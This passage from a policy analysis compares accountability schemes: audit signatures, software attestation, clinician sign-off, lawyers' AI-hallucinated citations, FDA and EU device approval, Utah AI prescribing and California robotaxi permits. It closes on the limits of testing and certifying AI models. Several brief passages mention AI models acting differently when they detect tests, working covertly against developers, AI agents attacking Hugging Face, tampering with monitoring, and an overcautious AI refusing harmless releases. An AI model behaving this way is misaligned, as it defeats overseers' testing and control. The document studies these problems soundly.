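But British auditors had another new reason to be careful. For accounting periods starting on or after 6 April 2008, it became a crime to knowingly or recklessly include something misleading in an audit report, punishable by an unlimited fine. ICAEW's *Audit-related provisions*, a guide from an accountants' professional body, lists this offence alongside the signature rule. Comparing British companies with foreign ones can't separate the effects of the two changes, because British auditors faced both at about the same time. The signature may have mattered mainly because it identified the person who could be prosecuted, or it may have added nothing to the effect of the new offence.

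The United States has a milder rule. Since January 2017, accounting firms have had to name the partner in charge of an audit on a form filed with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator for auditors. The partner doesn't have to sign anything, and the firm can file the form up to 35 days after the audit report becomes public. The PCAOB argued in the Federal Register (2016) that partners would take more care if investors could trace a bad audit to them. Accounting firms replied that partners already faced inspections, lawsuits and their own firms' quality checks.

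Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that several measures of audit quality improved in the first year after the rule, and that audits became faster and more expensive. But they compared each year with the one before, so anything else that changed in 2017 could explain the results.

In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) dealt with this by finding companies that the rule should not have affected. Some already named their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and kept the recording or transcript online. Others had received their audit reports in the months just before the rule began. If audits improved as much at these companies as at the rest, naming the partner can't have been the cause.

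The researchers found no significant difference on eight of nine measures. On the ninth, newly named partners' clients became quicker to record bad news in their profits. Fees at these companies rose about 4 percent more than at companies that had already named their partners, but no more than at companies audited just before the rule. Chan Li worked on both this study and the British one, so their different results are unlikely to come from a difference in the researchers' general outlook.

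| Country | What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Partner signs the report, and misleading reports become a crime | American and other European companies | Stricter audits, higher fees |
| Netherlands | Partner signs the report | British companies | No substantial change in quality |
| United States | Firm names the partner in a separate form | Companies that had already named the partner, or whose audits came just before the rule | No clear change on eight of nine measures |

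The American study could have missed a real effect of naming people. It covers only one year, and its margins of error include effects of up to a third of a standard deviation, which is larger than the drop in pollution in Gujarat. Being listed in a database may also matter less than signing, as some investors argued when the PCAOB gave up its original plan for a signature. But Dutch audits did not noticeably improve even though partners signed them.

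Personal exposure can also make people too cautious. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (Abbott, Boland and colleagues, 2022) found that after the American rule took effect, auditors issued more warnings that a company might not survive, including more about companies that then survived. An auditor may suffer if their name is attached to a company's collapse, whereas a needless warning mostly hurts the company. An AI safety officer in the same position might refuse harmless releases or fill a report with so many caveats that readers would find it harder to tell which mattered.

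### What software makers told the US government

The largest experiment with signed statements about software followed a breach of US federal agencies. Hackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, had got in by inserting malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the government to set security standards for the software it buys. The result was a self-attestation form on which a company's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, would state that the company followed certain secure practices, such as protecting the systems it builds software on and checking for vulnerabilities before release. A company could instead submit an assessment by an approved outside body.

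Agencies began collecting the forms in 2024. In January 2026 the White House's budget office withdrew the requirement. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called it "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored the risks from insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the form. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the administration had earlier dropped a plan to write the requirement into the government's purchasing rules, which many in the industry took as a sign that the requirement would be withdrawn.

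"Unproven" is fair, since nobody seems to have measured whether companies that signed the form wrote safer software, but "burdensome" is more doubtful. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner speaks for SAFECode, a software security industry group, which did not find the form especially burdensome. The group's main complaint was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own guidance. Lipner argues that any company with a mature security programme would already be following these practices.

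That suggests the form made little difference to careful companies, which could sign it without changing anything, or to careless ones, which could sign it too because agencies did not routinely check. It might have helped companies in between, whose managers asked whether it was safe to sign and discovered what their engineers weren't doing. Relaxing the requirement may not reduce paperwork much. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects the ad hoc approach to create more uncertainty for companies, which may now face different demands from each agency (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

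Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly or recklessly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An insider who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. The Justice Department announced in 2021 that it would use the Act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity.

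Defence contractors had to score themselves on 110 security requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110, and one of them, MORSECORP, reported 104. Its own consultant later put the score at −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure for almost a year, by which time it had received a subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle. Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million the same year over claims that it had sold agencies products with security weaknesses while misrepresenting their security. It denied the allegations. The Justice Department did not need to show that anyone had broken into the machines.

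Whistleblowers matter here because outsiders rarely know when a company's statement is false. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle a case brought by its former head of cybersecurity, who received $2.61 million of it. An engineer at an AI company who knows that a signed-off safety test never took place could bring a similar case, but only if the company made the false statement to obtain federal money.

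Even these sums may not deter everyone. A company that would have to spend $1 million on security, and expects to pay $4.6 million if caught lying about it, profits from lying unless the chance of getting caught is above about 22 percent. There are far too few settlements to suggest that the risk is that high for a typical contractor, though a contractor also risks losing future work.

The Pentagon decided to use outside assessments as well as the threat. It began writing its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification into new contracts in November 2025, mainly requiring self-assessments at first. Under its timetable, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information generally need an outside assessment from November 2026. The Pentagon estimated that, at the middle of the certification's three levels, about 77,000 companies would eventually need an outside assessment and about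 4,000 could assess themselves. Assessments take place every three years, but a senior official at each company must affirm every year that it still complies, so that the government has someone to hold responsible in between.

The outside assessor makes a false score harder to sustain. But contractors choose and pay their assessors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. While the government came to trust contractors' signatures less, the White House began asking for fewer signatures on ordinary software.

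### The clinician who approves the software

The National Health Service (NHS) in England requires a signature from someone who has a professional licence to lose. Under its standards for digital health products, the manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. The manufacturer lists what could go wrong and how it has reduced each danger. For an AI tool that writes up consultations, one entry might be a wrong drug dose in the patient's notes. The officer then approves the safety case, the written argument that the product is safe enough to use. A hospital that installs the product needs its own officer to approve a safety case for how its staff will use it.

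The officer's signature is closer to an engineer's seal than to an executive's certificate, because the signer should understand the hazards and help manage them. But the officer usually works for the company that wants to sell the product, as did the Boeing employees who approved designs for the regulator.

Many products seem to be in use without the approvals. Oskrochi and colleagues (2025) used freedom-of-information requests to ask NHS organisations in England about the digital products they had deployed. The organisations reported almost 15,000 deployments, and only about a quarter had full documentation under both standards. Some of the other products may have been too simple to pose much danger. Others may have had a safety case that the hospital couldn't find, and so couldn't use to protect patients.

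AI has added to the problem. In June 2025 NHS England warned that tools for transcribing and summarising consultations were in wide use even though some did not meet its standards. Doctors like these tools because they save time, and a hospital that waits for the paperwork can't use them in the meantime. No one seems to have compared rates of patient harm with approved and unapproved products, so it is unclear whether the officers' signatures make products safer.

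### Lawyers and the cases that don't exist

Lawyers are the best test of what happens when a professional signs something that an AI system wrote. They have signed court filings for generations, and under the US federal courts' Rule 11 the signature certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The rule applies whether a person or an AI system wrote the first draft. A judge can fine a lawyer who breaks it, and a state can take away the lawyer's licence.

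In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case about an injury on a flight, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it returned several court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Newspapers around the world covered the story, and nearly all American litigators have probably heard of it.

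Personal signatures have not stopped AI-invented material from reaching courts. Researcher Damien Charlotin's public database now lists more than 1,000 decisions worldwide in which courts dealt with such material. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose, but lawyers at large firms have made the same mistake. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), one lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its contents into a brief without checking them. The court-appointed official who read the brief was almost persuaded by the invented cases before he looked them up. He ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000.

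Penalties have become tougher. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines and embarrassment were evidently not deterring people. One of the three had added the citations, and the other two had their names on the filings but hadn't checked them. Some judges began to require a separate certificate about the use of AI. A federal appeals court considered a similar rule and dropped it in 2024. Lawyers who ignore the certificate they already sign may well ignore a separate one about AI too.

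Signatures may have an effect even though the number of cases is growing. If ten times as many filings involve AI and lawyers become twice as careful, the number of bad filings will still rise fivefold. Courts have also become better at spotting bad filings. Nobody has a good count of how many filings contain AI-written material, or of how many of those contain an invented case, so we can't tell whether lawyers are learning.

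Still, these results are discouraging, because the conditions for sign-off are nearly ideal. The signer is a trained professional with a career at stake. The false statement is specific, and checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes. Most of the lawyers weren't lying. They trusted a fluent text, or assumed that a colleague had checked it, and signed as they had signed hundreds of other documents.

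An executive who signs a safety report on an AI model has a much harder time checking it than a lawyer who signs a court filing. The report may summarise thousands of test results, some of them written up by the model's predecessors, and the executive cannot verify a summary with a quick search. Opposing lawyers are also paid to find mistakes in a court filing, whereas no outsider can check a developer's safety report in this way unless a law or contract gives them access to the tests behind it.

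## What has happened where AI products already need official approval?

A regulator that decides which products may go on sale can demand the tests behind a developer's safety report. AI medical devices and driverless cars already need this kind of permission. Most medical AI products have been cleared by showing that they are similar to an older product, and researchers have rarely checked whether patients do better with them. California's permits for driverless cars have mattered most after the cars were on the road, because the state could suspend or restrict those permits when something went wrong.

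### Clearance by comparison

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise all but the least risky medical devices before companies can sell them. Its public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. About 97 percent of AI devices reached the list through a route called 510(k), which requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Both must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness.

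Suppose a company writes software to mark possible wrist fractures on X-rays. The company might run it on 1,000 old X-rays, compare the results with specialists' readings, and show that it does about as well as a fracture detector the FDA cleared earlier. If the FDA then clears the software, a hospital knows that it finds fractures about as well as the earlier product did, on images like those. The hospital still doesn't know whether the software works on X-rays from its own older machines, or whether its doctors will treat more fractures correctly with it.

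Comparing new devices with older ones can also let standards slip. If each new detector could find 1 percentage point fewer fractures than its predicate and still count as equivalent, the tenth successor to a product that found 92 percent of fractures could find only 82 percent. The FDA doesn't use a fixed margin like this, but Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about evidence in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Many predicates never had rigorous clinical tests, so a new device can inherit that lack of evidence.

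Two other routes have stricter requirements. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate can go through De Novo classification, where the company has to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison with an earlier product. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical evidence. Of the AI devices authorised up to late 2023, 2.9 percent took the De Novo route and 0.4 percent had premarket approval.

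Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials measured something that matters directly to patients, such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's own documents. An outcome trial would be excessive for some of these products, such as software that measures the volume of an organ, but three is very few for products that already influence diagnoses.

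The paper also cites a well-known failure, a sepsis warning system from the software company Epic that missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis. But Epic's system had never gone through FDA clearance, so the example shows what can happen when hospitals adopt medical AI that no regulator has examined. It supports having an official check, even an imperfect one.

### Recalls and missing clinical tests

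If clearance lets weak products through, some of them should later be recalled. An FDA recall can be a correction, such as a software update, or a withdrawal from sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the recall database and found that companies had recalled 60 of them, many of them more than once. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

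About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. This is partly because newer devices, such as those cleared in 2023, haven't been on sale long enough for a late recall. But the first year was still the worst in the researchers' estimates that allow for this. About 3.4 percent of devices had a recall in their first year, and another 3.1 percent over the next two years together. Better testing before sale might have caught faults that appear this early.

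Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their past records. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from companies listed on the stock market. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast. A simpler explanation is that large listed companies sell more devices to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault.

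*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that missing tests matter this much. The study followed 903 devices up to August 2024. The last column of the table shows the study's modelled estimate for a typical radiology device that combines software with equipment and has no reported problems.

| Clinical study before clearance | Devices | Recalled | Estimated risk of recall in the first year |
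|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% | 5.4% |

In the raw figures, devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. After adjustment for other differences, the risk for devices without a study was only about a third higher, and the margin of error included no difference. Hardware was one of those other differences. Companies recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1 percent of stand-alone software. A scanner can overheat or lose its connection no matter how well its AI was tested.

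The model may also understate the effect. It adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers already reported, but a poorly tested device would presumably cause more of those problems, which would then lead to the recall. So missing tests probably do raise the risk somewhat, but neither study can show by how much. Companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways.

Ren and colleagues' results on how people use the devices are more suggestive. Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported problem in use, such as staff not operating the software as the manufacturer expected. A test on stored images can't reveal such problems. The fracture detector could be accurate on every X-ray and still do harm if tired doctors stopped looking at the images it left unmarked.

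### The evidence behind European marks

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE marking. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, a notified body must assess most diagnostic software. Under the older rules, many companies could attach the mark themselves. Companies must provide clinical evidence and keep monitoring the product after it goes on sale. The AI Act will add its own requirements from August 2028.

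The clinical evidence stays confidential, so a hospital mostly has to rely on what researchers publish. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for papers about 100 AI radiology products with the CE marking and found at least one for only 36 of them. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the search for 173 products and found that the share with at least one paper had risen to 66 percent by March 2023.

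Most of these papers are about whether the software works technically or gives accurate answers. Only 31 percent of the products had a study of wider effects, such as whether the software helped radiologists read scans better, changed patients' treatment or saved money. Fewer than half of the newer papers were independent of the company selling the product.

Much of the evidence was also published after the products went on sale. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share with a published paper rose from 39 to 81 percent in under three years. Hospitals were therefore buying many of these products before any study of them had been published. Some of the weakest products may have left the market in the meantime, which would make the remaining ones look better, but only 13 of the original 100 had been discontinued or were no longer on the register.

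A company that has published no paper may still have shown an assessor a good unpublished study, but the hospital can't tell whether it did. The hospital learns that the product was approved but not why, so it can't judge whether a fracture detector, for example, was tested on patients like its own.

### Approving changes before they happen

Companies can improve AI software every few weeks, but clearance covers a particular version. In 2025 the median AI device took 142 days from submission to clearance, according to IntuitionLabs. At that pace, a company that needed a new clearance for each update, and waited for one before submitting the next, could get only two updates cleared a year.

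The FDA uses predetermined change control plans to handle later changes to a device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

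For the fracture detector, a plan might allow the company to retrain the software on images from new X-ray machines. The company could release a new version only if it found at least 92 percent of the fractures in a fixed set of 2,000 X-rays, with no more false alarms than before. Using the software on children's wrists would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

This saves time without giving up the check, because the FDA approves the test and the pass mark before the company knows the result. A company that picks its pass mark afterwards can always choose one that its product meets. But the FDA has to trust the company to run the test honestly, and a test set becomes less useful if developers tune version after version to it.

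Only 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan. Many companies had probably designed their products before they knew what a plan had to contain, because the FDA issued its first final guidance only in December 2024. Companies may also find it hard to predict what they will want to change.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has tried a different way to allow AI to do the work of a licensed profession. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive particular rules for one company for 12 months, during which the company reports back to the office. In the first medical pilot, software from the start-up Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that 190 common drugs were eligible. Painkillers and drugs for attention disorders were among those excluded.

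Doctors' oversight of prescription renewals decreases in stages. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can act alone, and about 10 percent of later prescriptions are randomly selected for review. State officials also describe a middle phase, in which a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it.

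A second pilot began in October 2026, using Nolla Health software that writes new prescriptions for acne treatments. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The state could learn little from a clean record over the first 100 patients. If the software makes a serious mistake in one prescription out of 200, there is a 61 percent chance that the first 100 prescriptions contain no such mistake. By the 500th patient that chance falls to 8 percent, so the problem would probably have shown up, provided that the physician notices mistakes. These numbers of patients seem reasonable for creams and gels from a short list, because a wrong choice will rarely do lasting damage, but they would be far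 too small for blood thinners.

The physicians' attention is the weak point. A doctor who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may hardly read the next one, much as lawyers signed briefs without looking up the cases they cited. The state could test for this by slipping in a few requests that a doctor should refuse.

The acne agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids the company to suggest in its advertising that the state endorses the product. Nor can the company use its terms of service to escape liability for harm the software causes. This matters more as physicians approve fewer of the prescriptions, since by the last stage most patients will have one that no doctor approved. In England's health service, by contrast, a clinician has to approve the safety case for the whole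 product, even if nobody approves each use.

Patients may not distinguish permission from endorsement. Factual statements are allowed, including "authorised by the state of Utah", which many people would read as a recommendation.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, worried that the software would renew prescriptions without enough clinical oversight. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that patients were getting the usual standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about the later phases.

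The board can only advise. The office that set up the pilot can cancel it, but that office has a mandate from the legislature to run such experiments and may not want one to fail. It also relies heavily on the company's own monthly reports. It had received two after about three months, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents. The software and the supervising clinicians had sometimes disagreed, but Doctronic's analyses rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. An outside team did find weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

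### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. Another agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may charge passengers. When the first robotaxi companies got their deployment permits, the rules required each company to certify that it had tested its cars and was satisfied that they were safe, but the DMV could suspend the permit.

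The DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, three weeks after a crash in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by first showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video, that connection problems may have interrupted it, and that nobody had told the officials about the dragging.

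Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and it paid a $500,000 fine, which was minor compared with the loss of the permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, got a narrower penalty. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where California's order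 didn't apply. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week.

Waymo says nobody was hurt in these incidents, and its safety record looks good. Across 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company counted 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. An independent study of about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans.

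These figures don't contradict the DMV. A good average can include places with poor results, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reported that Waymo's advantage in the same study was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. Freeways probably account for a small share of Waymo's miles, because it began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025 and stopped them for part of the following summer. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, which makes it hard to draw conclusions from miles driven earlier.

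### What the power to suspend adds

A safety label would have done little about the problem in construction zones, because Waymo's passengers were getting where they wanted to go and the people most at risk were the road workers behind the barriers. Waymo could have kept the label on its cars throughout, and the label might have been accurate about crashes.

The DMV could act before anyone was hurt. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash in every 20 million freeway miles, and a robotaxi fleet has driven 5 million. Even if the robotaxis were four times as dangerous as human drivers, there would be a 37 percent chance that they had not yet had a serious crash. A regulator that waits for injuries will often wait too long, so it needs reports of near misses, such as a car entering a closed lane. It also needs to know how far the cars have driven on each type of road, and with which software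 version, to interpret those reports.

Cruise's case shows why the regulator should get the original recordings as well as the company's account of them. The company owns the cameras and may be the only party that knows what happened in the seconds after a crash. Similarly, a hospital using the fracture detector may notice that a patient came back with an untreated fracture, but it may not know that the software missed it or that other hospitals have seen the same mistake.

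Suspension doesn't fix the fault, though. California had already restricted Waymo's freeway driving in May 2026 after similar incidents. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but by November its cars were driving into construction zones again. The DMV now wants Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to these hazards before the cars return. The value of this requirement will depend on whether the DMV tests the cars itself or accepts another statement that they are ready.

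Medical recalls take longer. When Lee and colleagues finished their study, 59 percent of the AI device recalls were still unresolved, and 20 of them had been open for more than three years. A company can stop a whole robotaxi fleet in a day, but thousands of hospitals may each have to install a correction to a medical device.

### What approval costs in delay

Stricter rules may have kept some medical AI out of Europe. Antonissen and colleagues counted 44 new radiology products in 2020, 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. They attributed the fall to the new regulation and to investors losing interest in a crowded market. American figures suggest that the regulation was the larger cause, since the FDA's AI authorisations rose from 114 to 162 over the same period, and a crowded market should have discouraged companies there too. But the comparison is imperfect, because the American count includes other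 specialties and new versions of old products, and some European companies may have rushed to get certified in 2020 under the easier rules. Nobody has estimated how many patients missed out on a useful product or avoided a bad one.

Taking a good product away also does harm. If the insurance institute's crash rates held on freeways, every million miles passengers travelled with human drivers instead of Waymo would mean almost three extra crashes. No one has shown that the rates hold there, and a single car driving into a road crew could do more harm than many minor collisions.

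How much testing to require before sale depends on how fast the regulator can spot and stop a bad product afterwards. Suppose the fracture detector would prevent 1,000 missed fractures a month across the country if it works, and cause 3,000 a month if it has a hidden fault. A trial that would reveal the fault takes a year. If the software works, waiting for the trial leads to 12,000 missed fractures that it would have prevented. If it is faulty and nobody would otherwise notice for a year, the trial prevents 36,000, so the trial is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 25 percent. If good monitoring would expose the fault within two months, skipping the trial would cause at most 6,000 missed fractures, and the trial is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above two-thirds. The FDA and the DMV can therefore approve products sooner if they get better data on how those products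 perform after approval, as long as the harm builds up gradually enough for them to step in.

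## Can a certificate stay true of a model that keeps changing?

A fracture detector does one job, so a regulator can choose a test and a pass mark for it. A general-purpose AI model writes code, answers medical questions and ranks job applicants, and its developer may change it many times a year. A certificate for the model's behaviour can stay accurate only if it covers one version in one use and lapses when either changes. In the closest existing practice, outside researchers work inside Anthropic and OpenAI and produce reports rather than certificates.

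Suppose the maker of the ranking tool rents a general-purpose model from a large developer and gives it written instructions for judging applications. An assessor finds that the tool treats men and women alike. A month later the developer replaces the model with a newer version, and the tool starts to favour men, although its maker changed nothing.

The tool could also change while the model stays the same, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". New instructions, a looser filter, access to a search engine or a rule that sends some requests to a different model can alter how a system behaves.

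Assessors can't work out how a model will behave by inspecting its inner workings either. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) list the opacity of large models among the obstacles to auditing AI in *Can AI be Auditable?*, along with poor documentation and a lack of standard tools. Assessors therefore rely heavily on tests. But a model can answer the same question differently each time, so a passed test shows only what the model did on that occasion.

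### What a clean test result proves

Suppose an assessor runs 3,000 independent tests that represent real use and finds no failures. If the model failed 0.1 percent of the time, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but if people use the model a million times a day, the result is compatible with up to about 1,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the assessor would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

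Real tests give weaker assurance than this, first because they are rarely independent. An assessor might write 100 scenarios and reword each one 30 times. If the model handles all 30 versions of a scenario the same way, the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 3 percent, or 30,000 failures a day.

Tests may also not represent what people do with the model. Even representative tests can reveal little about rare uses. If 1 percent of use consists of long tasks in which the model controls a computer, only about 30 of the 3,000 tests will cover such tasks. The model could pass all 30 and still fail at almost one in ten such tasks in use.

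Some users will also look for failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 rewordings of a forbidden request, a person who tries 700 rewordings has about an even chance of getting one.

The bound also holds only if the assessor recognises every failure. If the assessor misses half of them, the bound doubles. Such judgments can greatly affect even experienced testers' results. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the measurement depended heavily on how METR handled the data.

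A developer can also exploit chance by repeating an assessment and reporting only the best result. A model that fails 0.1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 fresh tests in one attempt, but a 51 percent chance of doing so at least once in 14 attempts. An assessor therefore needs to know how many attempts the developer made.

A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and more tests can't solve that problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why it isn't enough to test the final version before release. Apollo, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, also points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and that the danger depends partly on how the company monitors it. According to Apollo, tests of a final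 version could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### Ways to keep a certificate accurate

One solution is to certify the organisation. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can stay valid through any number of model updates because it doesn't certify the model. But an assessment of an organisation can go deeper. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI within their own companies. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than tied to product releases. An assessment of this kind still doesn't help an employer who wants to know whether this month's ranking tool is fair.

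A certificate for one version in one use would help that employer more. It might cover the ranking tool with a named model, fixed instructions and fixed filters, used on English-language applications for office jobs. A claim that narrow can be tested. But the tool's maker has to be able to keep that version, and the developer that rents out the model may withdraw it. Freezing software can also leave it insecure, since most known flaws in Common Criteria products became public after certification.

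An expiry date doesn't keep a certificate accurate. If the developer updates the model every two weeks, a one-year certificate will cover about 26 versions, of which the assessor has tested one. It makes more sense for particular changes to trigger a new check. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes: a thorough review of the company's governance once or twice a year, an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of the model's behaviour.

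It is hard to decide which changes should require a new assessment. Requiring one for every edit to the instructions may lead the maker to put off useful repairs, but requiring one only for "major" changes gives the maker a reason to call its changes minor. The assessor could avoid some disputes over this by agreeing beforehand on the tests for expected changes, as the FDA does for some medical devices.

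Continuous monitoring doesn't depend on anyone declaring a change, but it works better for common failures than for rare ones. An assessor who runs 3,000 new tests every day will notice almost at once if an update raises the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, because the daily count will jump from about 3 to about 15. But if the rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, the assessor should expect only 0.3 failures a day, and would need about ten days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. By then a model with a million uses a day would have failed about 1,000 times.

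Formal proof can cover every possible case, but only for a narrow property that someone can state exactly. Nobody can write "fair to women" or "gives good medical advice" as a formula that covers everything people mean by it. An engineer could prove that the ranking tool's software deletes the field for an applicant's sex before the model sees the application, but the model might still infer the applicant's sex from a first name or mention of a women's football team.

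Proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around a model. If a program blocks every payment above $500 until a person approves it, a proof that the block always works will remain valid whichever model is used. The model could still make a thousand payments of $499 without approval.

For the ranking tool, the best approach is probably to certify one version for one use, let the certificate lapse whenever the model or the instructions change, and test the tool regularly with paired applications. This seems practical because the tool does only one thing. The same approach is much harder for the underlying model, which has thousands of uses and whose most serious failures may be rare.

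### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want company-wide audits of the developers of the most capable models, at one of four assurance levels. Each level adds to the access provided by the level below. The last column gives their view as of January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume that large investments start soon.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What auditors could still miss | When feasible |
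|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of several versions through the developer's interface, a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the systems' workings, training and testing logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
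| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections of facilities at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

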